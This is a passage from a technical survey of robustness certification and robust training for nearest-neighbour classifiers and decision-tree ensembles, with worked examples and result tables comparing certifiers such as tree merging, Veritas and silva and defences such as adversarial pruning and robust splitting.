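Suppose a 3-NN rule with two classes labels x as −. To get the label +, the input must be at least as close to two stored + points as to every stored − point, except possibly one. For each + point, the attacker can therefore ignore one of the boundaries between it and the − points. Ignoring the farthest boundary helps most, but the attacker must still move x at least the distance to the second farthest. Two + points have to meet this condition, so the lower bound is the second smallest of these distances.

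Suppose the rule has one feature, with examples labelled − at −3, 1 and 2 and examples labelled + at 5 and 7. The input is 0.

| + example | Distance to boundary with −3 | With 1 | With 2 | Second farthest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 3.5 | 3 |
| 7 | 2 | 4 | 4.5 | 4 |

The bound is 4, which is also the true radius. Just above 4, the three nearest examples are 5, 2 and 7, so the vote goes to +.

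For any odd k, let h be (k + 1)/2. For each stored point of the other class, the bound takes the distance from x to the h-th farthest boundary. It then takes the h-th smallest of these distances. The running time does not depend on k. With more than two classes, the bound still holds if all labels other than that of x count as one class.

Wang and colleagues tested this bound on images of the digits 0 and 8. The table gives mean ℓ2 distances over 100 images.

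| k | Lower bound | Best attack | Lower bound ÷ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.268 | 2.494 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 2.230 | 3.089 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 2.201 | 3.417 | 0.64 |
| 7 | 2.193 | 3.636 | 0.60 |
| 9 | 2.183 | 3.786 | 0.58 |

They call both bounds tight, which is fair for k = 1 but generous for k = 9, where the true average could be anywhere between 2.183 and 3.786. The attack is a heuristic, so it may account for part of the gap. But the lower bound also has a weakness that matters more as k grows. With k = 9, the input must come close to five + points at once, but the bound is calculated from each of them separately. The calculation even allows different − points to be ignored for different + points, although a single input has only one set of neighbours.

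### Adding up the best leaves

For tree ensembles, Chen and colleagues certify a chosen ℓ∞ distance ε. Suppose the ensemble adds up its leaf values and x has the label −, meaning that the total is negative. The simplest version has three steps:

1. In each tree, keep only the leaves whose boxes come within ε of x.
2. Take the highest value among the remaining leaves of each tree, and add these values up.
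3. If the sum is negative, no input within ε has the label +.

The sum of each tree's highest reachable leaf value is an upper bound on the ensemble's output because no input can reach a higher-valued leaf in any tree. The bound may be too high because the best leaves of different trees may not overlap, in which case no single input reaches them all. A binary search finds the largest ε that the method can certify.

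To tighten the bound, Chen and colleagues merge trees. They split the ensemble into small groups, list the combinations of overlapping leaves in each group, and treat each combination as a leaf of one larger tree. The new leaf's value is the sum of the original leaf values. When every pair of boxes in a combination overlaps, all the boxes share a common region that is itself a box, so the larger trees can be merged in the same way.

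The running example has three trees that vote +1 or −1. T1 votes +1 if x1 > 5, T2 votes +1 if x1 ≤ 3, and T3 votes +1 if x2 > 6. The input is (4, 4).

| ε | Best of T1 | Best of T2 | Best of T3 | Sum of the three | Sum after merging T1 and T2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −3 | −2 − 1 = −3 |
| between 1 and 2 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | 0 − 1 = −1 |
| above 2 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +3 | 0 + 1 = +1 |

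Without merging, the certified distance is 1. Merging T1 and T2 removes the impossible combination in which both vote +, so their best joint value is 0. The certified distance rises to 2, which is the true radius.

Merging T1 and T3 instead would not have helped. Between 1 and 2, their best joint value is 0 and T2 adds 1, so the sum is still positive. Chen and colleagues group the trees in the order they appear in the ensemble, so whether two conflicting trees are merged early is a matter of luck.

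Repeating the process until one tree remains gives the exact answer, but the number of combinations can grow exponentially. Stopping after any round still gives a valid bound.

A second refinement takes one leaf from each tree, requires each leaf to overlap the next, and finds the sequence with the highest total. This excludes conflicts only between neighbouring trees. In the example, it gives 2 without any merging because T1 and T2 are neighbours. On the HIGGS data, it raised the certified distance from 79% to 82% of the exact radius but took 22 seconds per input instead of 1.3.

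### How close the forest bounds come

The table shows results for standard boosted trees, using merging without the second refinement. The linear relaxation is the mixed-integer program of Kantchelian and colleagues with all its variables allowed to take fractional values. All distances are mean ℓ∞ values.

| Dataset | Exact radius | Merging | Merging ÷ exact | Linear relaxation | Time, exact | Time, merging |
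|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | .210 | .208 | .99 | .064 | 0.012 s | 0.001 s |
| Diabetes | .049 | .042 | .86 | .015 | 0.061 s | 0.018 s |
| IJCNN | .030 | .026 | .87 | .008 | 4.6 s | 0.10 s |
| Covtype | .028 | .022 | .79 | .005 | 355 s | 3.4 s |
| HIGGS | .0028 | .0022 | .79 | .00035 | 68 min | 1.3 s |
| Webspam | .00076 | .0005 | .66 | .0002 | 47 s | 0.40 s |
| MNIST, 2 and 6 | .057 | .046 | .81 | .016 | 23 s | 0.59 s |
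| MNIST | .011 | .011 | 1.00 | .003 | 367 s | 5.1 s |
| Fashion-MNIST | .014 | .012 | .86 | .003 | 19 min | 11.8 s |

Merging certified between 66% and 100% of the exact radius, while the linear relaxation certified between 13% and 31%. The ratios for Covtype, HIGGS, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST are less certain because the exact averages on these datasets cover 50 inputs and the merging averages cover 500.

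The relaxation is weak because it lets a feature be partly above and partly below a threshold. In the running example, it treats x2 as half above and half below 6 and gives a bound of 1. It also took 50 minutes per input on HIGGS.

On the standard MNIST model, a decision-based attack in the same comparison needed an average change of .070, more than six times the certified distance. The exact radius was .011, so almost all of the gap arose because the attack missed closer adversarial examples.

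Chen and colleagues also tested a robustly trained MNIST model with 200 trees. Its verified accuracy at ε = 0.2 was 78%, though some of the remaining digits may also be safe. Certification took 12.6 seconds per digit, compared with about ten minutes for the exact program. The linear relaxation gave an average bound of only 0.019 on this model, so fewer than a tenth of the digits in the sample can have had a bound of 0.2 or more.

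The region around x can be any box, so the method can also certify changes to selected features. Chen and colleagues let one MNIST pixel vary while fixing the others, and found many pixels that cannot change the prediction on their own.

### What the two certificates share

The bounds for k-NN and for forests are both too low because they drop constraints that must hold jointly. The 1-NN bound requires the input to cross only one boundary of a cell. The tree-by-tree bound requires each leaf to be near x, but doesn't require the leaves to overlap.

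Restoring some of these constraints tightens both bounds. Giving a positive weight to a second stored point requires the input to cross two boundaries together, which raised the bound from 1 to 1.41 in the nearest-neighbour example. Merging two trees requires two leaves to overlap, which raised the bound from 1 to 2 in the tree example. Restoring all the constraints gives the exact radius in both cases.

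The formula for halfway boundaries does not apply to forests, because they have thresholds instead of boundaries between pairs of stored points. Adapting the formula to thresholds would not help, because there is no difficult inner problem to approximate. The ℓ∞ distance to a leaf tuple's box already equals the distance to the farthest threshold that the input must cross.

Forests are difficult to certify because they have so many tuples. A 1-NN rule has only one candidate region for each stored point, so a certifier can check them all, approximating the distance to each. A forest certifier can compute the distance to each region exactly, but there are too many regions to list, so it approximates the set of valid tuples. Merging does not carry over to k-NN because it relies on the regions being boxes. Regions with slanted boundaries can overlap in pairs without all sharing a common point.

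### Distances other than ℓ∞

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees*, extended merging to other norms. (The first author is not the Wang of the nearest-neighbour bound.) The inputs within ε of x form a box in ℓ∞, so the pairwise test covers them too, but they don't form a box in ℓ1 or ℓ2. In the running example, suppose ε is 2.5 in ℓ1. The + leaf of T1 is 1 away from x, the + leaf of T3 is 2 away, and the two leaves overlap. But their common region is 3 away, so no input within 2.5 of x reaches both. The extended method therefore measures the distance from x to each merged box and drops the boxes more than ε away.

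Merging only T1 and T2 now certifies an ℓ1 distance of 2, although the true radius is 3. Certifying 3 requires merging all three trees, because any change in x1 leaves less of the ℓ1 budget for x2.

Certifying the simplest ensembles, in which each tree has a single test, takes polynomial time in ℓ∞ because every feature can move by up to ε whatever the others do. Wang, Zhang and colleagues prove that the same problem is NP-complete in ℓ1 and ℓ2, where the features share the allowed change. Crossing a threshold uses up part of that change and lowers the score, so choosing which thresholds to cross is a knapsack problem. Their approximate method divides the allowed change into small steps, works through the features one at a time, and rounds in the attacker's favour so that the bound stays valid.

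With ensembles of 20 trees, merging in ℓ1 and the exact program left the same share of test inputs uncertified on four of five datasets. On the fifth, which contains the digits 2 and 6, merging left 8.8% uncertified and the exact program left 8.6%. Merging was two to eight times as fast. These ensembles were small, so the results are weak evidence about models with hundreds of trees.

One-test trees become easy to certify again when the limit is on how many features change rather than how much each one changes, because a certifier can sort the features by how much each can lower the score. This test exposed a weakness in models trained to be robust under ℓ∞. For every Diabetes test input, the model either misclassified the input or changed its prediction after a change to one feature. For the digits 2 and 6, this was true of 26% of test inputs.

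### Veritas and ensembles with several classes

Merging 50 trees in pairs takes at most six rounds, and each round can take exponentially more work than the one before. Devos and colleagues point out that most of this work does not improve the bound. Veritas, their best-first search described earlier, always extends the partial tuple that currently determines the bound.

One experiment compared Veritas with merging on boosted trees for MNIST, with 50 trees of depth 5, in 1,260 binary searches of ten steps each. Both methods had ten seconds per step. Veritas gave a tighter bound on the ensemble's output every time, but it certified a larger distance in only 15.5% of the searches and the same distance in the rest. It reached merging's best bound faster than merging did in 98% of the calculations, and more than 1,000 times faster in 59%.

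Veritas can also find adversarial examples, whereas merging finds one only if it runs to the end. Pixel values are whole numbers, so the radius is too, and in 99% of the searches the adversarial example and the lower bound left only one possible value for it. The conference version by Devos and colleagues reports that Veritas's advantage is greatest under strict time limits.

For ensembles with more than two classes, certifiers usually compare two classes at a time. This is enough to find the radius, because the prediction changes as soon as any class overtakes the original one. It may not be enough if the attacker wants a particular class, because that class must beat all the others on the same input. *Robustness Verification of Multi-Class Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Cascioli and Davis, 2024) describes a forest in which class 0 beats class 1 only for people shorter than 200 cm and beats class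 2 only for people of 200 cm or taller, so no input gets the label 0 even though each comparison has a solution.

On six real datasets, comparing classes in pairs left between 7% and 30% of targeted problems undecided. The pairwise method fails to certify some safe inputs, but its proofs are still valid, because the attack is impossible if class 0 cannot beat one of the other classes within ε. Devos, Cascioli and Davis call the undecided results incorrect, which is too strong for a certifier. Their extension of Veritas considers all the classes together and decided every case, taking about a second or less per problem on average.

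### Abstract interpretation for forests and nearest neighbours

Abstract interpretation checks a program by running it on whole sets of inputs instead of single ones. *Abstract Interpretation of Decision Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Ranzato and Zanella, 2020) applies it to forests in a tool called silva. Silva starts with the box of all inputs within ε of x and computes a range of possible scores for each class. If no other class can reach the original class's score, the box contains no adversarial example. Otherwise, silva cuts the box along the leaves of the next tree and tests the pieces.

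For the running example with ε = 1.5, T1 and T2 can each vote either way and T3 must vote −, so there can be between 0 and 2 + votes and the first check is inconclusive. Cutting the box at x1 = 5 leaves at most one + vote on either side, which certifies 1.5. The first check uses the same relaxation as the tree-by-tree bound, but silva tightens it by dividing the inputs instead of merging the trees. When every test in the trees involves a single feature, the method eventually determines whether an adversarial example exists within any given ε.

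On MNIST, Ranzato and Zanella allowed each pixel to change by one brightness level out of 255. A forest of 25 trees of depth 25 classified 96.2% of the test digits correctly, but only 39.3% were both correct and certified. The whole test set of 10,000 digits took 29 seconds. With a boosted ensemble of 100 trees, 93.0% were both correct and certified, but on sensor readings from electric motors, the forests were more stable than the boosted ensembles.

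VoTE is an earlier verifier that also divides the input space into boxes. Silva was 1.7 times as fast as VoTE on the largest forest that VoTE could finish, and 6.6 times as fast on the largest boosted ensemble. Some inputs remain very hard, however, and one motor reading took 23 minutes with a boosted ensemble of only 25 trees.

Ranzato (2024), in *Robustness verification of k-nearest neighbors by abstract interpretation*, applied the same technique to k-NN. The simplest version represents each feature by an interval, which can lose precision. Suppose a 1-NN rule stores (4, 2) with the label − and (4, 8) with the label +, and the input is (4, 4). The label stays − for any ℓ∞ perturbation smaller than 1. For ε = 0.95, the distance to the − point can be as large as 3.10 and the distance to the + point as small as 3.05. These ranges overlap, so a certifier that compares only them cannot prove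 that the label stays −. But the two extremes occur at different inputs, with x1 at 4.95 and 4, so the comparison again drops a joint constraint, here that both distances must be measured from the same input.

Ranzato also uses zonotopes, which track changes that affect several quantities at once. Part of a shared change can therefore cancel when a certifier compares two distances that depend on the same feature. Unlike silva, this method is approximate and may fail to certify a safe input.

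### Certifiers of 2025 and 2026

The strongest recent result for k-NN is the exact certifier that Ranzato, Shakeel and Zanella (2025) present in *Exact Robustness Certification of k-Nearest Neighbors*, which certifies every input that is safe. It divides the region around x into hypercubes and uses a graph of which stored points are closer than others. They report significantly higher certification rates than earlier methods, and the certifier still scales to widely used datasets. For 1-NN in ℓ2, the quadratic programs of Wang and colleagues already gave exact answers.

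For forests, much recent work still relies on older certifiers. *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (Chandra, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) used the tool of Chen and colleagues to check 2,200 test points from the IJCNN data and counted 258 robustness violations. Unless the merging finished, some of these may be safe inputs that the tool failed to certify. The paper itself studies glitches, where a prediction flips and then flips back as one feature rises slightly. Finding a glitch is also NP-complete, but a mixed-integer program could handle most ensembles of up to 1,000 trees of depth 8 in about an hour and a half.

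*Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) checks models of earthquake damage with an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all be true at once. The answers are exact, but Devos, Cascioli and Davis note that SMT solvers tend to be slower than mixed-integer programs on tree ensembles. Mixed-integer programs are also slow on some models. In the experiments of *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, verification took 0.1 to 1,000 seconds, depending mainly on the dataset, and the time grew exponentially with model size.

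Another approach is to restrict the ensemble. In *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues show that specially trained boosted trees can be certified in polynomial time.

For an ordinary forest, Veritas is probably the strongest certifier when there are few inputs to check and the ensemble is large, although its designers wrote the 2024 paper that calls it state of the art. For many inputs on the same forest, the precomputed maps of Khouna and colleagues look stronger, because each exact search is fast once the maps are ready.

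## Training that changes the cells

The attacks and certificates described so far treat the classifier's cells as fixed, but training can change them. One aim is to keep the boundaries between labels away from the data, which makes the robustness radius larger. Another is to arrange the cells so that a certifier can find the radius quickly. Achieving one aim doesn't guarantee the other, since a certifier can quickly check a single tree whose thresholds almost touch the data, but may take hours to check a robust forest.

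### Deleting training points

If two stored points of a 1-NN rule have different labels and lie close together, both have a small radius because the boundary runs halfway between them. More training data makes this worse where the classes overlap. In *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2018) proved that, under mild conditions and for any fixed k, the radius of a k-NN rule at an input where both labels are possible shrinks to zero as the training set grows. (This is a third Wang, who also worked on the region-based attack.) Their guarantee of a larger radius requires k on the order of √(dn log n), which is about 1,500 for 10,000 points with 25 features, ignoring constant factors. They therefore kept k at 1 and deleted training points.

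Yang and colleagues extended this idea to other classifiers and called it adversarial pruning. For a chosen r, they delete as few training points as possible so that any two remaining points with different labels are at least 2r apart. They then train a classifier on the remaining points.

Suppose a dataset with one feature has − examples at 1, 2 and 3 and + examples at 2.5, 7 and 8, and r is 1. Three pairs with opposite labels are too close, and all of them include the + example at 2.5, so deleting it is enough. The 1-NN boundary nearest the example at 2 then moves from 2.25 to 5, so the radius there rises from 0.25 to 3.

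In general, finding the fewest deletions is a graph problem. The graph has one node per training point and a link between any two points that are too close and have different labels. At least one end of each link must be deleted, so the deleted points form a vertex cover. With two labels, every link joins a − point to a + point, so the graph is bipartite and the smallest vertex cover can be computed from a largest matching, which is a largest set of links that share no nodes. A standard algorithm finds such a matching in O(m√n) time for n points and m links. With three or more labels the problem is NP-hard, but a greedy method deletes at most twice as many points as necessary.

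Wang and colleagues considered keeping the largest separated subset but rejected it because the subset can be unstable even in large datasets. Their method first finds the points whose label agrees with a clear majority of many neighbours, and for which that label also has a clear majority everywhere within distance r. It keeps all of these points, then deletes as few of the others as possible to make the remaining set separated. Yang and colleagues omit the first step because they aim for a different ideal classifier.

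### The r-optimal classifier

Yang and colleagues score a classifier by its astuteness at r, the probability that a random labelled example gets the correct label and has a radius of at least r. Their r-optimal classifier starts from one set of inputs per label. The sets are at least 2r apart and are chosen to maximize the probability that a random example falls in the set for its own label. The classifier then assigns each label to all inputs in that label's set or within r of it.

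They prove that no classifier has a higher astuteness at r than the r-optimal classifier. Suppose a classifier labels an input u as − and an input v as +, both with a robustness radius of at least r. On the straight line from u to v, the first stretch of length r is labelled − and the last is labelled +, so u and v are at least 2r apart. The inputs on which any classifier is robust at radius r therefore form sets that meet the separation condition, and the r-optimal classifier uses the best such sets.

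When r is zero, this is the Bayes optimal classifier, which predicts the most probable label for each input. For larger r the two can differ sharply. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 10 and the label is + only between 4.9 and 5.1. The Bayes optimal classifier makes no errors, but its astuteness at r = 1 is only 78%, because every input between 3.9 and 6.1 is within 1 of an input that it labels differently. Predicting − everywhere gets 2% of inputs wrong but has an astuteness of 98%.

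The theorem describes an ideal classifier defined using the true distribution of the data. Yang and colleagues suggest, but do not prove, that a classifier trained on a pruned dataset comes close to this ideal. Whether it comes close depends on where its decision boundaries lie.

### What separation guarantees

For 1-NN, keeping retained training points with different labels at least 2r apart guarantees a robustness radius of at least r at each retained point. Let x be a retained point labelled −, and let z be any input less than r from x. Every retained + point is at least 2r from x, so it is more than r from z. The retained point nearest to z is therefore labelled −, and so is z. At an input a distance a < r from x, the radius is at least r − a.

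This proof uses one norm throughout, but Yang and colleagues pruned in ℓ∞ and chose neighbours in ℓ2. An input within a of x in ℓ∞ can be as far as a√d from x in ℓ2, while a point labelled + may be only 2r − a from that input. The argument then guarantees a radius of only 2r/(1 + √d), which is r/3 with 25 features. Test inputs also lie some way from the training points, and with r = 0.3 the average radius of the pruned 1-NN rules at those inputs ranged from .075 to .289.

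A decision tree can label every training example correctly and still have a much smaller radius than 1-NN at some of them. Suppose there is one feature, with − examples at 1 and 2 and + examples at 8 and 9. The classes are 6 apart, so 1-NN has a radius of at least 3 at every example. A tree with the single test x1 ≤ 2.01 also labels all four examples correctly, but its radius at 2 is only 0.01. The usual training algorithm avoids this by putting the threshold at 5, halfway between 2 and 8.

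With two features, halfway thresholds no longer solve the problem. Suppose the training set has − examples at (0, 4) and (10, 4) and a + example at (5, 5). The classes are 5 apart in ℓ∞, so a 1-NN rule using that distance has a radius of at least 2.5 at each example. The usual splitting criterion selects x2 ≤ 4.5 because it separates the labels perfectly, but all three examples then have a radius of only 0.5. A tree that tests x1 ≤ 2.5 and then x1 ≤ 7.5 would have a radius of 2.5 at every example, but the training algorithm does not choose it because the first test leaves one child with mixed labels.

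### When a robust tree exists

*Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (Moshkovitz, Yang and Chaudhuri, 2021) proves that separated data always allows a robust tree, though the tree may be too large to use. If the features run from −1 to 1 and the classes are at least 2r apart in ℓ∞, some tree of depth at most 6d/r is correct and robust at every training point. This tree cuts the features so finely that no cell lies near training points of both classes.

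A tree of depth D can have 2^D leaves, and for some datasets this exponential size is unavoidable. In one example, the training points are the 2^d corners of a cube, and the label depends on whether the number of positive coordinates is odd or even. The classes are 2 apart, the full width of the cube, yet a tree needs a size of at least 0.1 × 2^d to reach 60% accuracy. For 25 features, that is more than three million.

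Moshkovitz and colleagues also studied data that a flat boundary separates with a margin. On such data, ordinary training finds an accurate tree whose size does not depend on the number of features. The tree may not be robust, however, because a small change to the feature tested at the root can send an input into a different subtree.

A guarantee does hold for a special kind of tree called a risk score. A risk score is a list of conditions such as x1 ≥ 0.4, each worth one point, and predicts + if at least half of them hold. If the features are oriented so that higher values favour +, raising a feature can never turn a + into a −. Before training, the method shifts every feature by τ, down for + examples and up for − examples. Suppose the trained score correctly labels the lowered copy of a + example x. Any input within τ of x in ℓ∞ is at least as high as that copy in every feature, so it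 also gets the label +. The radius at x is therefore at least τ. The same argument works in reverse for − examples.

Their measurements show that an ordinary tree can be much less robust than the data allow. In the Ionosphere dataset the classes are 0.80 apart, so a 1-NN rule in ℓ∞ has a radius of at least 0.40 at every training point. An ordinary tree averaged only 0.15 at test points. The risk score averaged 0.28, but its accuracy was 86%, compared with 89% for the tree. In other datasets the classes are barely separated. In a collection of spam and ordinary e-mails, the closest examples of the two classes are 0.00006 apart, so the 1-NN guarantee is practically useless without pruning.

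### Scoring splits by their worst case

Robust splitting changes how the tree chooses its tests and leaves the training data alone. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, score each possible test as if an adversary could move every training example by up to ε before the split. The tree takes the test with the best worst-case score. (Most of the same people designed the merging certificate for tree ensembles.)

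In the example with three points, let ε be 1. The test x2 ≤ 4.5 reduces the impurity p(1 − p) by 0.222 on the unaltered data, compared with 0.056 for x1 ≤ 2.5. But all three examples lie within 1 of the threshold on x2, so an adversary could move them all to the same side, and the test would no longer separate them. No example lies within 1 of x1 = 2.5, so that test still reduces the impurity by 0.056 under attack, and the tree uses it first. The next test is x1 ≤ 7.5 for the same reason, and the finished tree has a radius of 2.5 at every example.

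Only the examples within ε of a threshold can change sides, but finding their worst arrangement is NP-hard in general, and training has to do it for every possible threshold. Chen and colleagues therefore approximate the worst arrangement. For single trees, they look for the one that sends nearly the same share of each class to the left, since such a split barely separates the classes. For boosted trees, they try only four arrangements: every example stays where it is, all the movable ones go left, all of them go right, or all of them swap sides. They use the lowest of the four scores as an estimate of the worst case.

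On three small datasets, robust splitting made the exact average radius of a single tree 2.7 to 3.7 times as large. Accuracy rose slightly on two of them and fell from 75% to 69% on Diabetes.

### Pruning and robust splitting compared

Yang and colleagues tested both defences on their nine datasets with r and ε set to 0.3. In the table, each gain is the average ℓ∞ radius of the defended classifier divided by that of the undefended one. The last two columns give test accuracy before and after pruning.

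| Dataset | Tree: pruning | Tree: robust splitting | Forest: pruning | Forest: robust splitting | Tree accuracy | Forest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian | 2.37 | 5.86 | 1.04 | 1.12 | .855, .835 | .845, .840 |
| Cancer | 1.19 | 1.09 | 1.26 | 1.54 | .930, .965 | .970, .965 |
| Covtype | 4.51 | 2.73 | 2.13 | 1.01 | .715, .680 | .750, .680 |
| Diabetes | 2.22 | 1.53 | 2.22 | 1.25 | .715, .670 | .755, .660 |
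| Fashion-MNIST, 0 and 6 | 2.57 | 2.33 | 1.77 | 1.10 | .805, .770 | .790, .755 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 3 and 5 | 2.06 | 3.03 | 1.41 | 1.23 | .995, .940 | 1.000, .925 |
| Fourclass | 3.04 | 1.23 | 3.59 | 1.92 | .900, .680 | .980, .665 |
| Halfmoon | 2.58 | 1.98 | 1.82 | 1.01 | .950, .670 | .930, .755 |
| MNIST, 1 and 7 | 1.32 | 3.97 | 1.26 | 0.92 | .975, .955 | .970, .945 |

Under the exact attack on single trees, pruning had the larger gain on six datasets and robust splitting on three. Robust splitting had its largest lead on Australian, with a gain of 5.86 against 2.37 for pruning. On MNIST, the gains were 3.97 and 1.32 respectively. The gains from robust splitting vary between studies. On the cancer and Diabetes data, Yang and colleagues found gains of 1.09 and 1.53, while the gains calculated from Chen and colleagues' own figures are 2.7 and 3.4.

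The forest figures are less reliable because they come from the approximate region-based attack. Both radii in each ratio are only upper bounds, so the true gain could be larger or smaller. The attack also starts from nearby training points of other classes. If it searches only the pruned training set, pruning weakens the attack as well as strengthening the forest, which would exaggerate the gain.

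Pruning can greatly reduce accuracy. The largest gain for forests, on Fourclass, came with a fall in accuracy from 98% to 66.5%. On Diabetes, pruning left 379 of 568 training points. About 65% of the examples in that dataset share one label, which would be roughly 370 of the 568, so pruning probably deleted nearly all of the other class. The pruned forest's 66% accuracy is close to that of a classifier that always gives the same answer. Such a classifier has an infinite radius, so the gain of 2.22 on this dataset means little.

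A smaller r can enlarge the radius almost as much while lowering accuracy far less. On Halfmoon with r = 0.1, pruning made the 1-NN radius 2.6 times as large and lowered accuracy from 92% to 91.5%. With r = 0.3, the radius was 2.8 times as large as without pruning, but accuracy fell to 84%.

Yang and colleagues also tried adversarial training, the standard defence for neural networks, which adds adversarial examples to the training set. It reduced the radius for 1-NN on eight of the nine datasets.

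### Boosting against the worst case

*Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) goes beyond robust splitting by accounting for the whole ensemble. Whenever the method adds a tree, it bounds the highest loss that an adversary could cause on each training example, using the worst reachable leaf of every earlier tree. It then chooses tests and leaf values that make the sum of these bounds small. While growing the tree, it counts each example at every leaf the example could reach within ε.

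The next table shows their results for boosted trees of depth 4 on the digits 2 and 6, with ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3. A mixed-integer program gave the exact error under attack.

| Training | Ordinary error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.4% | 89.6% |
| Adversarial training | 2.3% | 15.1% |
| Robust splitting | 0.5% | 6.9% |
| Worst-case boosting | 0.7% | 3.8% |

Worst-case boosting had a lower error under attack than robust splitting on all eight two-class datasets in the study. It works because of where it places the thresholds. In MNIST, more than 80% of the pixels are either 0 or 1. The ordinary model put many of its thresholds close to those values, so a tiny change to a pixel could cross them. The model trained with worst-case boosting put almost all of its thresholds between 0.3 and 0.7, which a pixel at 0 or 1 cannot cross if it can move by at most 0.3.

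### Trees with a single test

Ensembles of one-test trees are easy to check exactly in ℓ∞ because of their shape. Andriushchenko and Hein group the trees by the feature they test, so the ensemble's total is a sum of separate functions, one per feature. The worst total is then the sum of the worst values for each feature. To find each worst value, the certifier sorts the thresholds on that feature and checks every interval the perturbation can reach. The calculation takes O(T log T) time for T trees.

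The running example has this form. T1 votes +1 if x1 > 5, T2 votes +1 if x1 ≤ 3, and T3 votes +1 if x2 > 6; each votes −1 otherwise. From (4, 4) with ε = 1.5, x1 can reach all three of its intervals. T1 and T2 together contribute 0 below 3, −2 between 3 and 5, and 0 above 5. T3 must contribute −1 because x2 stays below 6. The highest total is therefore −1, and no input within 1.5 gets the label +. The same holds for every ε below 2, but the label can change just above 2, so the calculation gives the exact radius of 2. Adding up the best leaf of each tree separately certified a radius of only 1.

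This does not contradict the NP-completeness of the general problem, whose proof needs trees that test three features each.

One-test trees are less expressive and therefore less accurate. On the digits 2 and 6, robust one-test trees had an error of 3.0% without an attack and 9.1% under attack, compared with 0.7% and 3.8% for robust trees of depth 4.

Robust training can make deeper trees easier to certify. On a dataset of RNA sequences, the tree-by-tree upper bound on an ordinary boosted ensemble's error under attack was 47.1%, while the exact error was 37.6%. For the robust ensemble, the bound was 21.4% and the exact error 21.3%. The bound for robust ensembles was within half a percentage point of the exact error on all eight datasets. This is probably because few thresholds lie near the data after robust training, so there are few conflicts between trees that the bound does not account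 for.

### Keeping the thresholds of different trees apart

*Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* allows deeper trees but restricts their thresholds. It calls an ensemble large-spread for a maximum change k if thresholds from different trees on the same feature are always more than 2k apart. A feature that starts at xj can only reach values from xj − k to xj + k, a range of width 2k, so it can cross the thresholds of at most one tree. Changes that alter different trees' votes therefore use different features and cannot interfere with one another.

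For a forest that votes, the check has three steps:

1. For each tree, find the smallest change that alters its vote, using the exact method for single trees.
2. Sort these changes by size and take the smallest ones, just enough for a majority.
3. Combine their sizes. In ℓ∞ the combined size is the largest of them, in ℓ1 it is their sum, and in ℓ2 it is the square root of the sum of their squares.

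If the result is at most k, an adversarial example exists within k. Otherwise, the input is safe. With N nodes and m trees, the check takes O(N + m log m) time.

The running example is large-spread only for k below 1, because T1 and T2 have thresholds at 5 and 3 on the same feature. If T2 instead voted + for x1 ≤ 0, the thresholds would be 5 apart and the ensemble would be large-spread for k = 2.4. Changing T1's vote takes a move of 1, changing T3's takes 2, and no move within 2.4 changes T2's. Changing both T1's and T3's votes takes a move of 2 in ℓ∞, 2.24 in ℓ2 and 3 in ℓ1, so an adversarial example exists within 2.4 in ℓ∞ and ℓ2, but not in ℓ1.

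Calzavara and colleagues later extended the method to boosted trees, where an attacker has to weigh the size of each change against its effect. In one of their examples, moving one feature by 1 raises a tree's output from 0.2 to 0.3, while moving another by 5 raises it to 0.8. In ℓ∞, a change made for one tree does not reduce the change allowed for another, so the attacker can reach the best available leaf of every tree at once. The tree-by-tree bound is therefore exact for these ensembles. The problem remains NP-hard in other norms, but they give an algorithm that is fast in practice. Their checks were up to about 100 times faster than existing methods on ordinary boosted ensembles.

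Ordinary training almost never produces a large-spread ensemble. In the random forests tested for *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*, any two trees broke the condition, because trees tend to reuse the same important features and thresholds. The training method therefore grows more trees than it needs and adds them one by one, each time choosing the tree that conflicts with the current ensemble on the fewest features. It pushes conflicting thresholds apart by random amounts until no conflict remains, and discards the tree if this fails. For large ensembles, it can also divide the features into groups and train a smaller ensemble on each group, for example four ensembles of 25 trees.

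Both papers describe the resulting loss of accuracy as acceptable, and the voting ensembles were more robust than ordinary forests. The loss would probably be worse with few features. If a feature runs from 0 to 1 and k is 0.1, at most five trees can test it, because their thresholds must be more than 0.2 apart. The Diabetes data has eight features, so at most 40 trees could contain any test. The four datasets used for the voting ensembles had between 254 and 784 features, so the same limit per feature would allow many more trees to contain tests.

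The guarantee also holds only for distances up to k, which is chosen before training. If the check finds no adversarial example within k, the radius is larger than k, but measuring it exactly requires one of the slower general methods.

### Robust training in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* compared ordinary and robust training on six datasets. Besides the methods above, it included GROOT, a form of robust splitting that finds the best worst-case split in constant time per threshold, and the much slower Treant, which minimises the loss under attack at each split. The table shows median results on a fraud-detection dataset, with ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.00015.

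| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forest | .77 | .10 | 0.3 s |
| Ordinary boosted trees | .76 | .03 | 2.2 s |
| Forest with GROOT | .77 | .76 | 2.5 s |
| Forest with robust splitting | .76 | .73 | 2.2 s |
| Boosted trees with robust splitting | .74 | .41 | 3.1 s |
| Worst-case boosting | .78 | .78 | 2,823 s |

On this dataset, GROOT gave almost the same protection as worst-case boosting in about a thousandth of the time, with no loss of accuracy. The benefit of robust training depends heavily on the data. On Adult, a census dataset, an ordinary forest was already 84% accurate under attack, and the best robust method reached 85%. Treant did not finish within 48 hours on the larger datasets.

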